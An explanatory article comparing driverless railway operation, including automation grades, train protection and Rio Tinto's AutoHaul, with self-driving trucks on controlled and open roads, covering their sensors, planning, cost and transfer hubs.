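# Driverless trains and fixed-route vehicles as a precedent for self-driving trucks, and why variable routes are harder

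## What is being compared

A driverless truck is a goods vehicle that travels on public roads with nobody aboard to drive it. Such trucks began regular highway service only in 2025. Passengers have ridden in driverless urban trains since the 1980s, and the mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless iron-ore trains over long distances in Western Australia since 2018, using a system called AutoHaul. Railways are therefore an obvious place to look for a precedent. How far their experience applies to trucks depends on what allowed trains to run without drivers. The comparison is difficult from the start because railway and road-vehicle engineers describe automation on two different scales.

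### The railway's Grades of Automation

The railway scale comes from a standards body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC's *Railway applications* (2014) lists the basic tasks of running an urban train and, for each Grade of Automation (GoA) from 0 to 4, assigns every task either to staff or to the technical system. In slightly condensed form:

| Task | GoA 0 | GoA 1 | GoA 2 | GoA 3 | GoA 4 |
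|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a safe route and keep trains apart | Staff | System | System | System | System |
| Keep to a safe speed | Staff | Staff, with partial supervision by the system | System | System | System |
| Accelerate and brake | Staff | Staff | System | System | System |
| Avoid obstacles and people on the track | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Control doors and safe departure | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
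| Put the train into service and watch its condition | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Detect and manage emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System, control-centre staff or both |

The top row, GoA 1, matters most for trucks. A human still drives, but the system already sets the route and keeps trains apart. An interlocking prevents anyone from setting points and signals in unsafe combinations. Each train receives a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated point, and automatic train protection brakes a train that is about to exceed its authority or its permitted speed. By the time a railway automates acceleration and braking, at GoA 2, its drivers have long worked within limits that other equipment enforces. GoA 3 takes the driver out of the cab but keeps a member of staff on the train. At GoA 4 nobody needs to be aboard, though people in a control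 centre may still deal with emergencies.

IEC wrote the grades for urban passenger lines on a guideway that keeps out general road and pedestrian traffic, and the current edition, *Railway applications* (2025), still covers only urban passenger lines. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) point out in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* that the grades came long after the earliest GoA 2 and GoA 3 systems, so the scale describes arrangements that railways had already built.

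*A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations* (Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon, 2024) notes that people often apply the metro grades to other kinds of railway. A freight railway that describes itself as GoA 4 is therefore using a metro term. The paper describes a German research project that tried to extend the scale to main lines and had to add shunting, watching the track and overhead line for damage, noticing shifted loads, and talking to dispatchers. For three of the tasks on its list, the project left open who would be responsible at GoA 4.

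### The SAE levels and the operational design domain

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the usual reference for road vehicles, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Its six levels divide the work of driving between a human and a machine. That work includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching and responding to the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others, but not choosing the destination or route.

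At Level 0 the human does the whole driving task. A Level 1 feature either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 feature does both, while the human watches the road and supervises. From Level 3 upwards the vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task. Levels 3 and 4 differ in who responds when something goes wrong. At Level 3 a person must stay ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system handles its own failures, so anyone in the driver's seat may be asleep. For instance, if one of its computing modules breaks down, a backup module can bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state it must reach when it cannot continue. Level 5 would work the same way on any road and in any conditions that a typically skilled human driver could manage.

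A system at any level from 1 to 4 has an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is designed to work. One of SAE International's examples is a driverless truck that collects parts inside a fenced seaport and takes them by a prescribed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Its ODD is limited to the port and that route during daylight.

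A level means little without its ODD because, according to SAE International, a single number covers both the machine's role and the conditions in which it performs that role. Airport shuttles on enclosed courses have been Level 4 for decades, because physical barriers and a fixed course make the job fairly easy. A Level 3 system on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, faces what SAE International calls "a significantly higher technological bar". SAE International treats the levels as categories, not a ranking. It also says that no set of tests can establish a system's level. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it intended to build, so a company that describes its truck as Level 4 is stating a design goal, and the label isn't evidence of how well the truck meets it.

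### Why the scales do not match

The two scales don't always correspond. An airport shuttle can be both GoA 4 and Level 4, but the port truck is Level 4 and fits no grade above 0, because nobody outside the truck performs the task in the top row of the railway table. No signaller clears a path for it or holds other vehicles back, so it has to keep its distance by watching the traffic.

Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon found the same problem when they examined whether SAE's definition of the driving task could be applied to trains. They concluded that it could not be applied directly, because the track does the steering and train crews have duties that the definition omits, such as monitoring the train's condition and communicating with dispatchers. Setting points, confirming that the track is clear and planning the order of trains are also not part of the train's own tasks.

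They add that trains need long distances to brake because they are heavy and steel wheels grip steel rails poorly. On-board sensors are therefore useful only where a train drives on sight, slowly enough to stop before an obstacle, as in a shunting yard or sometimes when entering a station. At full speed, a main-line train relies on its movement authority and on the track ahead being clear. A truck has no movement authority and drives on sight at every speed.

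Some railway engineers have started to borrow the concept of an ODD from road vehicles. *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail*, from the German standards institute DIN, sets out a vocabulary for describing one, and Hunter and colleagues report a Chinese scheme that applies SAE's driving task and ODD to trains at GoA 3 and 4. *Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025) objects that an ODD lists the conditions a system was "specifically designed" for, whereas rolling stock is an amalgam of older designs, and proposes a different kind of model. Interest in ODDs is strongest for trains that must detect what is ahead of them, such as shunting locomotives or a proposed driverless Berlin S-Bahn with forward-facing cameras. A train that runs outside a protected metro line starts to need a description of its operating conditions, as trucks always have.

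### Three properties of a railway

The word "rail" runs together three properties that can occur separately: mechanical guidance by the track, a fixed route and a controlled way.

With guidance, the machine doesn't have to steer, but it also can't swerve, so a train that meets an obstacle can only brake. Guidance alone has done little to remove drivers. A tram in street traffic is as fully guided as any metro, yet UITP's *Automated metros*, a page from the international association of public transport, gives it as the example of GoA 0, the lowest grade of automation.

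A fixed route is a path that the operator knows in advance and drives repeatedly, whether or not other traffic shares it. Metro trains, trams and port trucks have fixed routes. This lets engineers survey every junction beforehand and test the vehicle on the route it will use. On a variable route, the operator picks a path for each load from a large road network, which will include roads the vehicle has never driven. Trains can have variable routes too. A freight train on a national network can take a different path on each trip, depending on how signallers set the points.

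On a controlled way, which may be track or road, the operator decides what may enter and where each vehicle may go. An open road is a public road shared with people and vehicles that no central operator directs. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) write that driverless trains generally run on dedicated routes behind barriers, often with a layout that makes collisions between trains physically impossible. They judge that most of these trains have almost no autonomy. Control also leaves engineers less to describe. According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), the decisive region for automated rail travel is the clearance gauge, the space close to the track, which is easier to model than a road scene.

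However, how much control a railway operator has varies. The IEC counts level crossings among the normal features of an urban line, and driverless underground trains in Nuremberg have shared tracks with conventional ones. Fisher and colleagues also warn that obstacles are more likely on tram, regional and high-speed lines than in metro tunnels, since people and animals cross the tracks and storms blow trees onto them. An operator directs every train on the line but has much less control over the public and none over the weather.

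Self-driving trucks have to steer wherever they run, so guidance doesn't distinguish one trucking operation from another. The other two properties can combine in four ways.

| | Controlled way | Open road |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed route** | Rio Tinto's AutoHaul iron-ore trains | Gatik's delivery trucks |
| **Variable route** | Komatsu's driverless haul trucks in open-pit mines | Ordinary long-haul truckload freight, with a human driver |

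AutoHaul runs trains on fixed routes, while long-haul truckload freight uses trucks on variable routes. Because they differ in both vehicle and route, we can't tell from the success or failure of either one which difference was responsible.

### Where each side stands in late 2026

Driverless operation is routine on metros and still rare on other railways. UITP counted 80 fully automated metro lines in 48 cities at the end of 2020, with more than 1,350 kilometres of track, about 8 percent of the world's metro infrastructure. Common rules for automatic train operation on European main lines took effect in 2023, according to Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership. The original design was for GoA 2, with a driver in the cab, and a later specification for higher grades adds a perception component to take over the driver's task of watching the track ahead. *Driving-Over Detection in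 the Railway Environment* (2026) still treats highly automated main-line trains as a goal, and one unsolved problem is how such a train would detect that it had hit something. American freight railways automate protection more than driving. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) puts the freight network at almost 140,000 route miles and reports that Positive Train Control, a form of automatic train protection, has covered every route mile where federal law requires it since the end of 2020. On the roads, Aurora began driverless highway freight in Texas in 2025, while Gatik works shorter, repeated trips between warehouses and shops. Driverless highway trucks have therefore been in regular service for less than two years, compared with four decades for driverless metros.

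People disagree about what this record implies for trucks, and there are four main views. Some would give trucks roads on which an operator decides what may enter, as on a railway. Others want to build an automated system that can drive on any public highway or street as it is. A third, more cautious group would limit driverless trucks to a few fixed routes that their developers know thoroughly. A fourth would keep people aboard trucks or move long-haul freight by rail instead.

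## The case for controlling the way

Railways made the track safe long before they removed the driver. Engineers were interlocking points and signals by the 1850s and detecting trains electrically by the 1870s, about a century before any city ran a passenger line without drivers. People who want operators to control the roads that driverless trucks use think this order explains the railways' success. On this view, developers should start by making the road safe, rather than by building a vehicle and expecting it to cope with anything it may meet.

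### Permission instead of sight

A simple formula shows how far a heavy train is from being able to drive on sight. A vehicle that slows at a steady rate a from a speed v travels a distance of v²/2a before it comes to rest. Typical figures for a train and a truck look like this:

| Vehicle | Speed (v) | Deceleration (a) | Stopping distance (v²/2a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy freight train | 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) | 0.15 m/s² | about 1,650 m |
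| Loaded truck, braking hard on a dry road | 65 mph (29.1 m/s) | 4.2 m/s² | about 100 m |
| Loaded truck, braking less hard | 65 mph (29.1 m/s) | 2.6 m/s² | about 160 m |

The truck is going faster but stops in a tenth of the train's distance or less. At the truck's speed, the train would need about 2.8 kilometres to stop. The formula leaves out the delay before the brakes take hold, and each second of delay adds 22 metres for the train and 29 for the truck.

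Real trains vary a good deal in how quickly they brake. *The use of lasers and other technology to improve level crossing safety* (Hughes, 2022) gives a stopping distance of 700 metres or more for a loaded Rio Tinto train, which weighs about 37,000 tonnes, but doesn't state the speed. If the train was doing 80 km/h, a 700-metre stop would mean it slowed at about 0.35 m/s², more than twice the rate in the table. It would still need more than four times the truck's stopping distance.

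The same formula, rearranged, gives the highest speed at which a train could safely be driven on sight. At a deceleration of 0.15 m/s², that speed is 34 km/h with a clear view of 300 metres and 20 km/h on a curve with a view of 100 metres. No long-distance railway could do useful business at those speeds, so railways rely on movement authorities. Sight is a poor substitute when a driver misses a signal. In a fatal collision near Perth in 2019, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Train collision highlights shared responsibility of train drivers and operators* (2024), a freight driver passed a caution signal and then a danger signal, and applied the emergency brake only when the stationary train ahead came into view.

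Better sensors would help, up to a point. Stuart, who heads sales and delivery in Australia for the signalling supplier Hitachi Rail, describes systems that can detect hazards up to 1.5 kilometres away. That is well over 700 metres but slightly less than the 1,650 metres in the table. However, no sensor on a locomotive can detect a hazard behind a hill, and a car can drive onto a crossing when the train is only 200 metres away.

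A truck can stop within 100 to 160 metres, and its cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can detect obstacles that far ahead. This weakens the case for copying the railway. Railways built their control systems because trains could not run fast without them, and driverless operation came much later as a by-product. Road vehicles have never needed such systems to run fast, so anyone who proposes controlling roads has to show that the benefits would justify the expense.

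### How a railway gives permission

Signallers need to know that a section of track is empty before they let a train into it. The usual detector is the track circuit, which the American engineer William Robinson patented in 1872. It sends a small electric current along the rails to a relay at the far end of the section, and the section counts as empty while the current arrives. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, so the current takes that shorter path, the relay drops, and the section counts as occupied. A broken rail or a flat battery has the same effect. The most likely faults therefore stop traffic unnecessarily, which is much better than letting a train into an occupied section. Some railways instead use axle counters, which count the wheels entering and leaving a section.

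The next safeguard is the interlocking. A signaller requests a route, and the interlocking allows it only if every section is empty, all the points are set correctly and locked, and no other route conflicts with it. The points then stay locked until the train has passed.

Once the route is secured, the train can receive its movement authority. A conventional line is divided into fixed blocks, and the basic rule is that only one train movement may have authority over a block at a time, as ATSB's *Ore train collision near Cloncurry final report* (2026) states for one line in Queensland. The rule works only if the position of the whole train is known. In the Queensland collision, a freight train stopped more than 300 metres short of the sign at the block limit, leaving its rear wagons obstructing the track, and another train ran into them.

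A movement authority sets an end point but no speed, so the on-board computer continuously calculates how fast the train may go. If the train can slow at a rate a and has a distance d left, its speed must not exceed √(2ad). At 0.15 m/s², that allows 62 km/h with 1,000 metres to go and 39 km/h with 400 metres. The braking curve plots these speeds against distance. The computer also needs the gradient, because gravity works against the brakes on a descent. On a downhill slope of 1 in 200, the example train loses about a third of its deceleration, and its stopping distance from 80 km/h grows from 1,650 metres to about 2,450.

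Automatic train protection enforces the curve. A separate system, automatic train operation (ATO), drives the train. It accelerates, coasts and brakes to keep time and save fuel, normally staying a little below the curve. If the ATO mistakenly lets the train go too fast, the protection system applies the brakes whatever the ATO is doing. As long as the protection works, a mistake in the driving software only delays the train by a few minutes.

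This division of labour lets engineers concentrate their most demanding safety work on the protection system, which has a narrow function, and gives them more freedom with the driving software. In Rio Tinto's AutoHaul, for example, one server in the operations centre manages safe train movements and a separate server runs the automatic driving, as Jackson reported in *Railway Gazette International* in November 2019. The driving software learns good practice from different human drivers and applies the best technique to each section of line. Rio Tinto can allow this because the train still can't pass the end of its authority.

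A truck on an open road can also carry a second system that checks the first. But without a movement authority, both systems have to work out a safe stopping point from sensor data, and the same misreading of the scene can cause both to get it wrong.

Older signalling systems show a train's authority to move as coloured lights beside the track or send it through the rails as a simple code. In Level 2 of the European Train Control System (ETCS), which AutoHaul uses, a control centre sends the authority by radio and can extend it or cut it back while the train is moving. Track circuits or axle counters still detect the trains, and the blocks are still fixed.

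Moving-block systems remove the fixed boundaries. Each train reports its own position, and the train behind may proceed up to a safety margin short of the first train's tail. For example, suppose two trains are travelling at 80 km/h on a line with two-kilometre blocks, and each needs about 1,650 metres to stop. Under fixed blocks, the second train must be able to stop before it reaches the occupied block, even if the first train has almost left it, so the minimum gap between them varies from about 1,650 to 3,650 metres. Under moving blocks, the gap need only be about 1,650 metres plus the margin. Busy metros have adopted moving blocks because they can run more trains on the same track.

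Freight railways find moving blocks harder to adopt because a long train can break in two. If the locomotive reports its position and nobody notices that half the wagons are missing, the system could direct the next train into them. Track circuits would register the abandoned wagons. AutoHaul began with fixed blocks. *Heavy Haul Freight Transportation System*, a paper by Yusuf, MacDonald and colleagues from AutoHaul's supplier, Hitachi, lists moving blocks among the possible later improvements.

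### From the Victoria line to Paris line 1

London Underground's Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that drove automatically under an automatic protection system. Trains picked up coded pulses from the running rails, and if the code stopped, the emergency brakes came on. Separate signals at fixed spots along the track triggered coasting and braking for stations. In an arrangement now classed as GoA 2, an operator in the front cab closed the doors and pressed a pair of start buttons, and the train then drove itself to the next stop.

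Kobe, in Japan, opened the driverless Port Liner in 1981, and Lille, in northern France, opened a driverless metro in 1983. Both cities built new lines for the purpose, each with a separate guideway and platform-edge doors that kept passengers off it. The trains run on rubber tyres over concrete, so driverless operation there didn't depend on the low-friction contact of steel wheels on rails. This supports the case for controlled roads, although guide rails still steer the trains.

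An operator can convert an old line to driverless trains, as RATP did with Line 1 in Paris, which dates from 1900. Between 2007 and 2012, RATP fitted platform doors at all 25 stations, installed new train control and introduced driverless trains while passengers kept using the line. For about a year, driverless trains shared the track with trains that still had drivers. But the line already had much of what driverless trains need, because it had excluded other traffic for a century and had used automatic driving, under a driver's supervision, since the 1970s.

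All of these are short urban lines. On European main lines, driverless running is still in field trials. *Results of automatically stabling* (Europe's Rail, 2026) describes one that used a converted Dutch passenger train. For long-distance freight, the evidence comes almost entirely from one mining company.

### AutoHaul

Rio Tinto's railway links iron-ore mines in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia, with ports on the Indian Ocean. A typical train has three locomotives and 240 wagons, is about 2.4 kilometres long and carries around 28,000 tonnes of ore. The longest haul in 2019 was about 500 kilometres. Controllers supervise the trains from Perth, 1,500 kilometres away. When AutoHaul began, the network had 1,700 kilometres of track and served 16 mines. It has since grown to about 1,980 kilometres and 18 mining operations, according to Western Australia's environmental regulator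 (DWER, 2026).

#### Taking the drivers out

Much of the groundwork predated AutoHaul. According to Jackson, the railway had already replaced lineside signals with coded track circuits, cut its crews to one driver, and in 2010 moved traffic control to Perth. It first tested automation after studies in 2006 and 2007. After a pause during a market downturn, Rio Tinto refitted 224 locomotives and 13,000 wagons with electronically controlled brakes in 2013 and 2014, while the railway was running at full capacity. It then began installing radio-based signalling on top of the old system, with a switch in each cab so drivers could use either. The new signalling was ready in 2016.

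The drivers came out in stages. The equipment has four modes:

- Passive: a driver controls the train by hand, under the new signalling and protection.
- Driver Assist: the driver still controls the train but gets advice on how to run it efficiently.
- ATO-Attended: AutoHaul drives, while a driver on board supervises and can step in.
- Autonomous: nobody is on board.

Rio Tinto spent much of 2017 running trains in the third mode. The national rail safety regulator gave its accreditation on 16 May 2018, according to Yusuf and colleagues, and the first loaded train with nobody aboard ran 280 kilometres from Tom Price to Cape Lambert that July. Rio Tinto completed deployment by December. By February 2019, 51 of the company's 57 sets of wagons and locomotives were running unattended. Rio Tinto left out the other six because they were near the end of their life.

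A driver still prepares each train. As Jackson describes it, the driver contacts the control centre, sets up the data link, gets down from the cab and turns on automatic operation with a switch on the outside. The control system sends the train off when the line is free. Blue lights on the roof warn people nearby that the train is in automatic mode. Drivers also continued to work in the ports and coastal yards, at the loading points of two mines, and on the extra "banking" locomotives that push trains up steep grades. Hughes reports that the banking locomotives became autonomous in 2020.

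Some of the former drivers joined response teams at points around the network. If a train stops on the main line, a team goes out to find the fault, make small repairs and either restart the automatic system or drive the train in by hand. The railway therefore still needs people who can drive trains, even on a controlled way. National Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto's driverless train system was a world first in rail technology* quotes the project's principal engineer, Lido Costa, as saying that nobody was meant to lose their job, though some older drivers chose to leave as the work changed.

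#### The crossings

AutoHaul does not have complete control of its track, because public roads cross it, including major highways. In 2022, Hughes counted 47 crossings with automatic warnings in AutoHaul territory, up from the 42 in Yusuf and colleagues' paper. Another 61 crossings serve farms and maintenance roads and are not open to the public, and Rio Tinto had bumper gates on them.

Rio Tinto has tried to extend control to the road at the public crossings. Besides lights and barriers, each crossing has lidar scanners that look for objects inside the crossing area. Closed-circuit cameras switch on as a train approaches so that controllers in Perth can watch. If the scanners find an obstruction, the system shortens the train's movement authority so that it ends before the crossing, and the train follows its braking curve to stop within that limit. When the crossing is clear again, the train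 gets a new authority. The locomotive doesn't have to recognise a car, or even have a camera pointing forwards, because the sensors are at the crossing and connected to the signalling.

Hughes reports that wildlife, vegetation, dust, low sun, maintenance workers, trains on the next track and the crossing's own reflective barriers all cause problems for the scanners. Hughes also says there has been "no true success", since no event has yet required the system to prevent a collision, but gives some encouraging cases. When a truck stayed in the crossing area too long, the train stopped about 55 metres away. When someone drove round the barriers, the train braked automatically. In another incident, monitoring equipment detected a failed set of warning lights, and the train halted before the crossing.

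Hughes acknowledges that the scanners can't help when a vehicle enters the crossing just as the train does, but notes that drivers who try to intervene in such cases rarely succeed either. Removing the driver therefore reduced safety at AutoHaul's crossings less than one might expect. But a train this heavy could hit a car and stay on the rails, and without a driver aboard, nobody might know about a collision in a remote area. Every locomotive therefore carries an impact detector and a video recorder, and after an alarm a controller checks the footage before deciding whether the train may continue.

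Rio Tinto replaced other parts of the driver's job in much the same way, by giving each known hazard its own detector and response. If a trackside detector finds equipment dragging under a wagon, the train stops. If an axle bearing is running hot, it slows to 40 km/h until its next stopping point. Track workers have had electronic protection for many years, and satellite positioning gives a second check on where they are. This approach suits a railway because the hazards are few enough to list and tend to occur in known places.

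Technology that lets a train detect whatever lies ahead is still experimental. ONRSR, Australia's national rail safety regulator, describes a Rio Tinto feasibility study of cameras that would recognise people and other obstructions on the track, and of transponders that would make a train sound its horn and flash its lights before a worksite. Hitachi Rail's *Australia* (2023) reports tests of AI-based detection over about 10,000 kilometres of the AutoHaul network, using equipment from Rail Vision and 4Tel. Three years later, 4Tel's offshoot 4AI Systems was still working towards regular use. Its chief technology officer, Mark Wood, told Marsh in *Collision Avoidance, the AI Way* (2026) that no railway was yet using the technology in full operations.

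If Wood is right, AutoHaul has covered its millions of kilometres without perception, the capability a self-driving truck most depends on. Advocates of control regard this as their best evidence because it suggests that a controlled way can make perception almost unnecessary. It would also mean that AutoHaul's record provides very little evidence of how well machines perceive a road.

#### Performance and cost

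Driverless trains had run more than 4.5 million kilometres by mid-2019, according to Rio Tinto. Yusuf and colleagues later put the total at over 11 million, with 98 percent of the equipped locomotives running autonomously, and Hughes put it at over 30 million by 2022. Shaun Robertson, an adviser on Rio Tinto's railway, told Jackson that drivers' times varied by five minutes either way on a section that takes about 25 minutes, while the variation under automatic operation was 30 seconds. This let controllers plan more precisely where trains would pass each other on single track.

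Robertson thought the largest single safety gain came from keeping train drivers off the roads. Drivers used to travel by car to relieve one another at remote points along the line, and AutoHaul removed the need for almost 1.5 million kilometres of these journeys a year.

On 13 May 2024 one of Rio Tinto's driverless trains ran into the back of a stationary one, derailing locomotives and wagons. Mining and Energy Union's *A catastrophic failure of safety systems* (2024) says that the stationary train had broken in two on a hill and that six workers were attending to it. The union believes that controllers meant to send an override to a crewed recovery locomotive so that it could approach the wagons, but sent it to the driverless train behind by mistake. Rio Tinto denied that anyone had been near the collision. It suspended the override procedure but maintained that its signalling, AutoHaul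 and operating procedures were safe, according to Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024). The rail regulator was still investigating in July 2024, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*.

This is only the union's account, and the union is a party to the dispute. If it is correct, it shows a weakness of relying on permission. The loaded train had no driver to question the order and no sensor to detect the wagons ahead, so once the order was wrong, nothing on board could prevent the crash. A driver might not have stopped in time either, but the union says a driver could at least have noticed that the order was meant for another train.

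Rio Tinto put the cost of the programme at $940 million, or about $550,000 for each of the original 1,700 kilometres of track. Railway Age's *AutoHaul* had earlier reported US$518 million, when about a fifth of train-miles were automatic, with staff on board. Either the cost rose by about 80 percent or the later figure includes more work.

That was affordable for this railway. Rio Tinto expected to produce 320 to 330 million tonnes of ore in 2019, so the whole programme cost less than $3 per tonne of that year's output. Robertson called the payback "very attractive". The company also owned the track, the trains, the mines and the ports, so it received nearly all of the benefit of the control it paid for. Few roads carry so much freight for a single owner. On a public highway, a government would have to pay for the control, thousands of haulage firms would share the gains, and everyone else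 would lose a lane.

### Attempts to give roads the same control

The United States made the most ambitious attempt. In 1991, Congress told the Department of Transportation to demonstrate an automated highway by 1997, and the department set up a consortium that included General Motors, the University of California, Berkeley, and Carnegie Mellon University. In August 1997, the consortium showed its work to the public on 7.6 miles of Interstate 15 near San Diego, in carpool lanes closed to ordinary traffic. Eight Buicks drove in a line at highway speed, about 6.5 metres apart. They steered by magnets in the road surface and used radio to coordinate their speed and braking.

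This was a controlled way, but the cars ran much closer together than trains do. A signalled train keeps far enough back to stop even if the train in front halts instantly. The cars were 6.5 metres apart, a gap that lasts less than a quarter of a second at 65 mph. They could travel that close safely only if they all braked at the same moment, which the radio link was there to ensure.

The economic case for the scheme was capacity. If each group of eight cars left 60 metres between itself and the next, one lane could carry over 5,500 cars an hour at 65 mph, compared with roughly 2,000 on an ordinary motorway lane. A lane that carried nearly three times the traffic might save a city from building two more.

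The demonstration showed that the technology could work on a short stretch of road, but the programme ended soon afterwards. The work had cost about $90 million in all. As research money tightened, the department withdrew its support and moved on to driver-assistance technology that carmakers could sell sooner. The consortium had not found a way to bring its own technology into use. Drivers had no reason to buy an equipped car until there were lanes to use it on, and states had little reason to reserve a lane for equipped cars while hardly anyone owned one. A railway avoids this deadlock because a single organisation can decide on the track and the trains together.

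Visitors to San Diego could also ride in Carnegie Mellon's cars and buses, which needed no magnets. The vehicles followed the lane with cameras and detected other vehicles with their own sensors, and in principle they could have mixed with ordinary traffic. Because these "free agents" could use existing roads, anyone could introduce them one at a time. The companies that now run driverless trucks in Texas have followed this second approach.

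Japan, which is short of truck drivers, has returned to the idea of control in a milder form. In March 2025 the authorities began setting aside a lane for automated trucks on about 100 kilometres of the Shin-Tomei Expressway, between Numazu and Hamamatsu, on weekday nights from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Roadside equipment warns the trucks about obstacles ahead and merging vehicles. The scheme uses an existing lane when traffic is light, which avoids the expense of building one, but it provides much less control than a railway has. The trucks get priority and information but no movement authority, and no barrier keeps cars from straying into the lane, so the trucks must still be able to drive on sight.

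The country's other plan goes much further. The transport ministry proposes an automated freight corridor of about 500 kilometres between Tokyo and Osaka, in tunnels or on separate tracks within the expressway's land. Unmanned electric carts would carry pallets along it day and night. The ministry aims for trials in 2027 or early 2028 and a first section in the mid-2030s. Press estimates in 2024 put the cost at up to 3.7 trillion yen, or 7.4 billion yen (nearly US$50 million) per kilometre.

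That is more than eighty times what AutoHaul cost per kilometre. Rio Tinto paid to automate a railway that already kept most traffic out, but Japan would be paying to create the controlled way itself, as most countries would have to do to get the same conditions for trucks. The corridor would also carry carts rather than trucks. The carts could not leave it, so workers or machines would have to transfer every load to an ordinary truck at each end to finish the journey on open roads.

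## The case for driverless trucks on today's roads

Truck developers want to avoid the expense of controlled roads altogether. A truck that drives on sight can operate on its own in ordinary traffic, so the companies that expect to profit bear the cost. But the truck itself has to do the work that signallers, interlockings and fences do for a train.

Developers disagree about which roads should come first. Aurora, of Pittsburgh, and Waabi, of Toronto, are each building a single driving system for highway freight. They plan to extend it route by route until customers rarely need to check which roads it can use. Gatik and Kodiak first used driverless trucks for more limited work. Gatik's box trucks shuttle between retailers' warehouses and shops, and Kodiak's carry sand on oilfield roads in West Texas.

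### How a self-driving truck works

A self-driving truck combines cameras, radar and lidar because each makes up for weaknesses in the others. Cameras can read signs and brake lights but work poorly in glare and darkness. Radar measures speed well and works through rain and dust, but its picture is coarse. Lidar measures shapes and distances precisely.

Aurora's long-range lidar sends out a continuous beam instead of pulses. The light's frequency rises and falls in a regular pattern, and the sensor compares each echo with the light it is sending at that moment. The difference in frequency gives the light's travel time, and therefore the distance it covered. If the truck and an object are getting closer, the Doppler effect also shifts the echo's frequency by 2v/λ, where v is the closing speed and λ is the wavelength. At 65 mph (29 m/s) and a typical wavelength of 1,550 nanometres, that shift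 is about 37 million cycles per second. Comparing the rising and falling parts of the pattern separates the effects of speed and distance. The sensor can therefore detect almost at once whether a truck ahead is moving or parked, while a pulsed lidar has to compare positions over time.

Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) gives the newest version a range of one kilometre, which leaves more than 34 seconds to react at highway speed. A loaded truck can stop within 100 to 160 metres if it brakes firmly, but doing so in traffic risks a rear-end collision. Stopping from 65 mph at a gentle 1 m/s² takes about 420 metres, and finding a gap in the next lane can take even longer.

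However, a lidar may detect an object that is too far away for the software to identify. Suppose a lidar's beams are 0.05 degrees apart. At one kilometre, neighbouring beams land almost 90 centimetres apart, so a stopped car returns only two or three points across its width. At 200 metres it returns about ten. The software can start slowing the truck after the first faint detection, while the sensors gather more points.

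The truck also carries a detailed map. Before a route opens, the developer drives it and records the lanes, ramps, signs and speed limits. The truck can find its position to within centimetres by matching its lidar readings to the map, even under a bridge that blocks satellite signals. The map also shows the road around the next bend, but only as it was on the day of the survey. If a road crew has since moved the lanes, the software has to follow the cones instead of the map. A year after its commercial launch, Aurora was still preparing a software release to handle heavier rain and the full range of construction zones on its highway routes.

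A driverless truck has to predict what other road users will do. For each nearby vehicle, the software generates several possible paths and gives each a probability. A planner then compares the truck's options against those paths. Suppose a car on an entry ramp has a 95 percent chance of merging behind the truck and a 5 percent chance of cutting in front. A planner that considered only the likelier outcome would hold its speed every time and have to brake hard at one merge in twenty. Slowing slightly adds a second or two at each ramp but avoids the hard braking when a car does cut in. Planners therefore weight the severity of each outcome by its probability and heavily penalise any path that could end in a crash.

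This tends to make the trucks drive courteously. *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler* (Fung, 2026) describes two Aurora trucks on the busy interstate between Dallas and Houston. One let several cars in from a ramp, and the other changed lanes to give room to a truck on the shoulder. Neither can sound its own horn to warn other drivers.

Finally, the truck has to carry out the plan even when a part breaks. In an ordinary truck the driver is the backup, and can still turn the wheel by force and pull over if the power steering fails. A driverless truck needs a second means of steering and braking, with its own power supply and computer, so that one fault can't leave it out of control. These parts are deep inside the vehicle, so a software company can't easily add them afterwards. Aurora and Waabi work with Volvo for this reason, and Aurora also works with Paccar, which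 makes Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks.

### Longer hours and transfer hubs

One commercial argument for driverless trucks is that they don't have to stop for rest. American rules let a truck driver drive for 11 hours and then require a ten-hour break. The run from Fort Worth to El Paso, about 600 miles, takes around ten hours, and Aurora says carriers find it difficult to staff and to finish in a day, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. Fort Worth to Phoenix is about 1,000 miles, or nearly 17 hours of driving at an average of 60 mph, so a driver working alone needs about 27 hours with the break. Two drivers taking turns could avoid the break, but the carrier would have to pay both. A driverless truck would need about 17 hours plus time for fuel and inspections.

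Under Aurora's planned subscription, a carrier would have to earn most of its return from these extra hours. The company sells transport in its own trucks for a target of at least $2 a mile, and from 2027 it plans to move customers to a subscription, in which they own the truck and pay at least 85 cents a mile for the driving system, according to *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. An American carrier spends roughly a dollar a mile on a driver's wages and benefits, so the subscription would save at most about 15 cents a mile on labour. Aurora reports that the trucks it runs for Werner, a large carrier, average more than 4,000 miles a week, about twice what a truck with a single driver usually manages.

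Freight doesn't start or finish on the highway, though. In the transfer-hub model, a local driver takes the trailer from a customer to a yard beside the highway. A driverless truck hauls it to a similar yard near the destination, where another local driver collects it. The local drivers handle the city streets, loading docks and tight reversing, and can go home every night. In Aurora's letter, Susan Adzick, president of the restaurant supplier McLane Restaurant, describes this division of work, with McLane's drivers keeping "the critical last mile".

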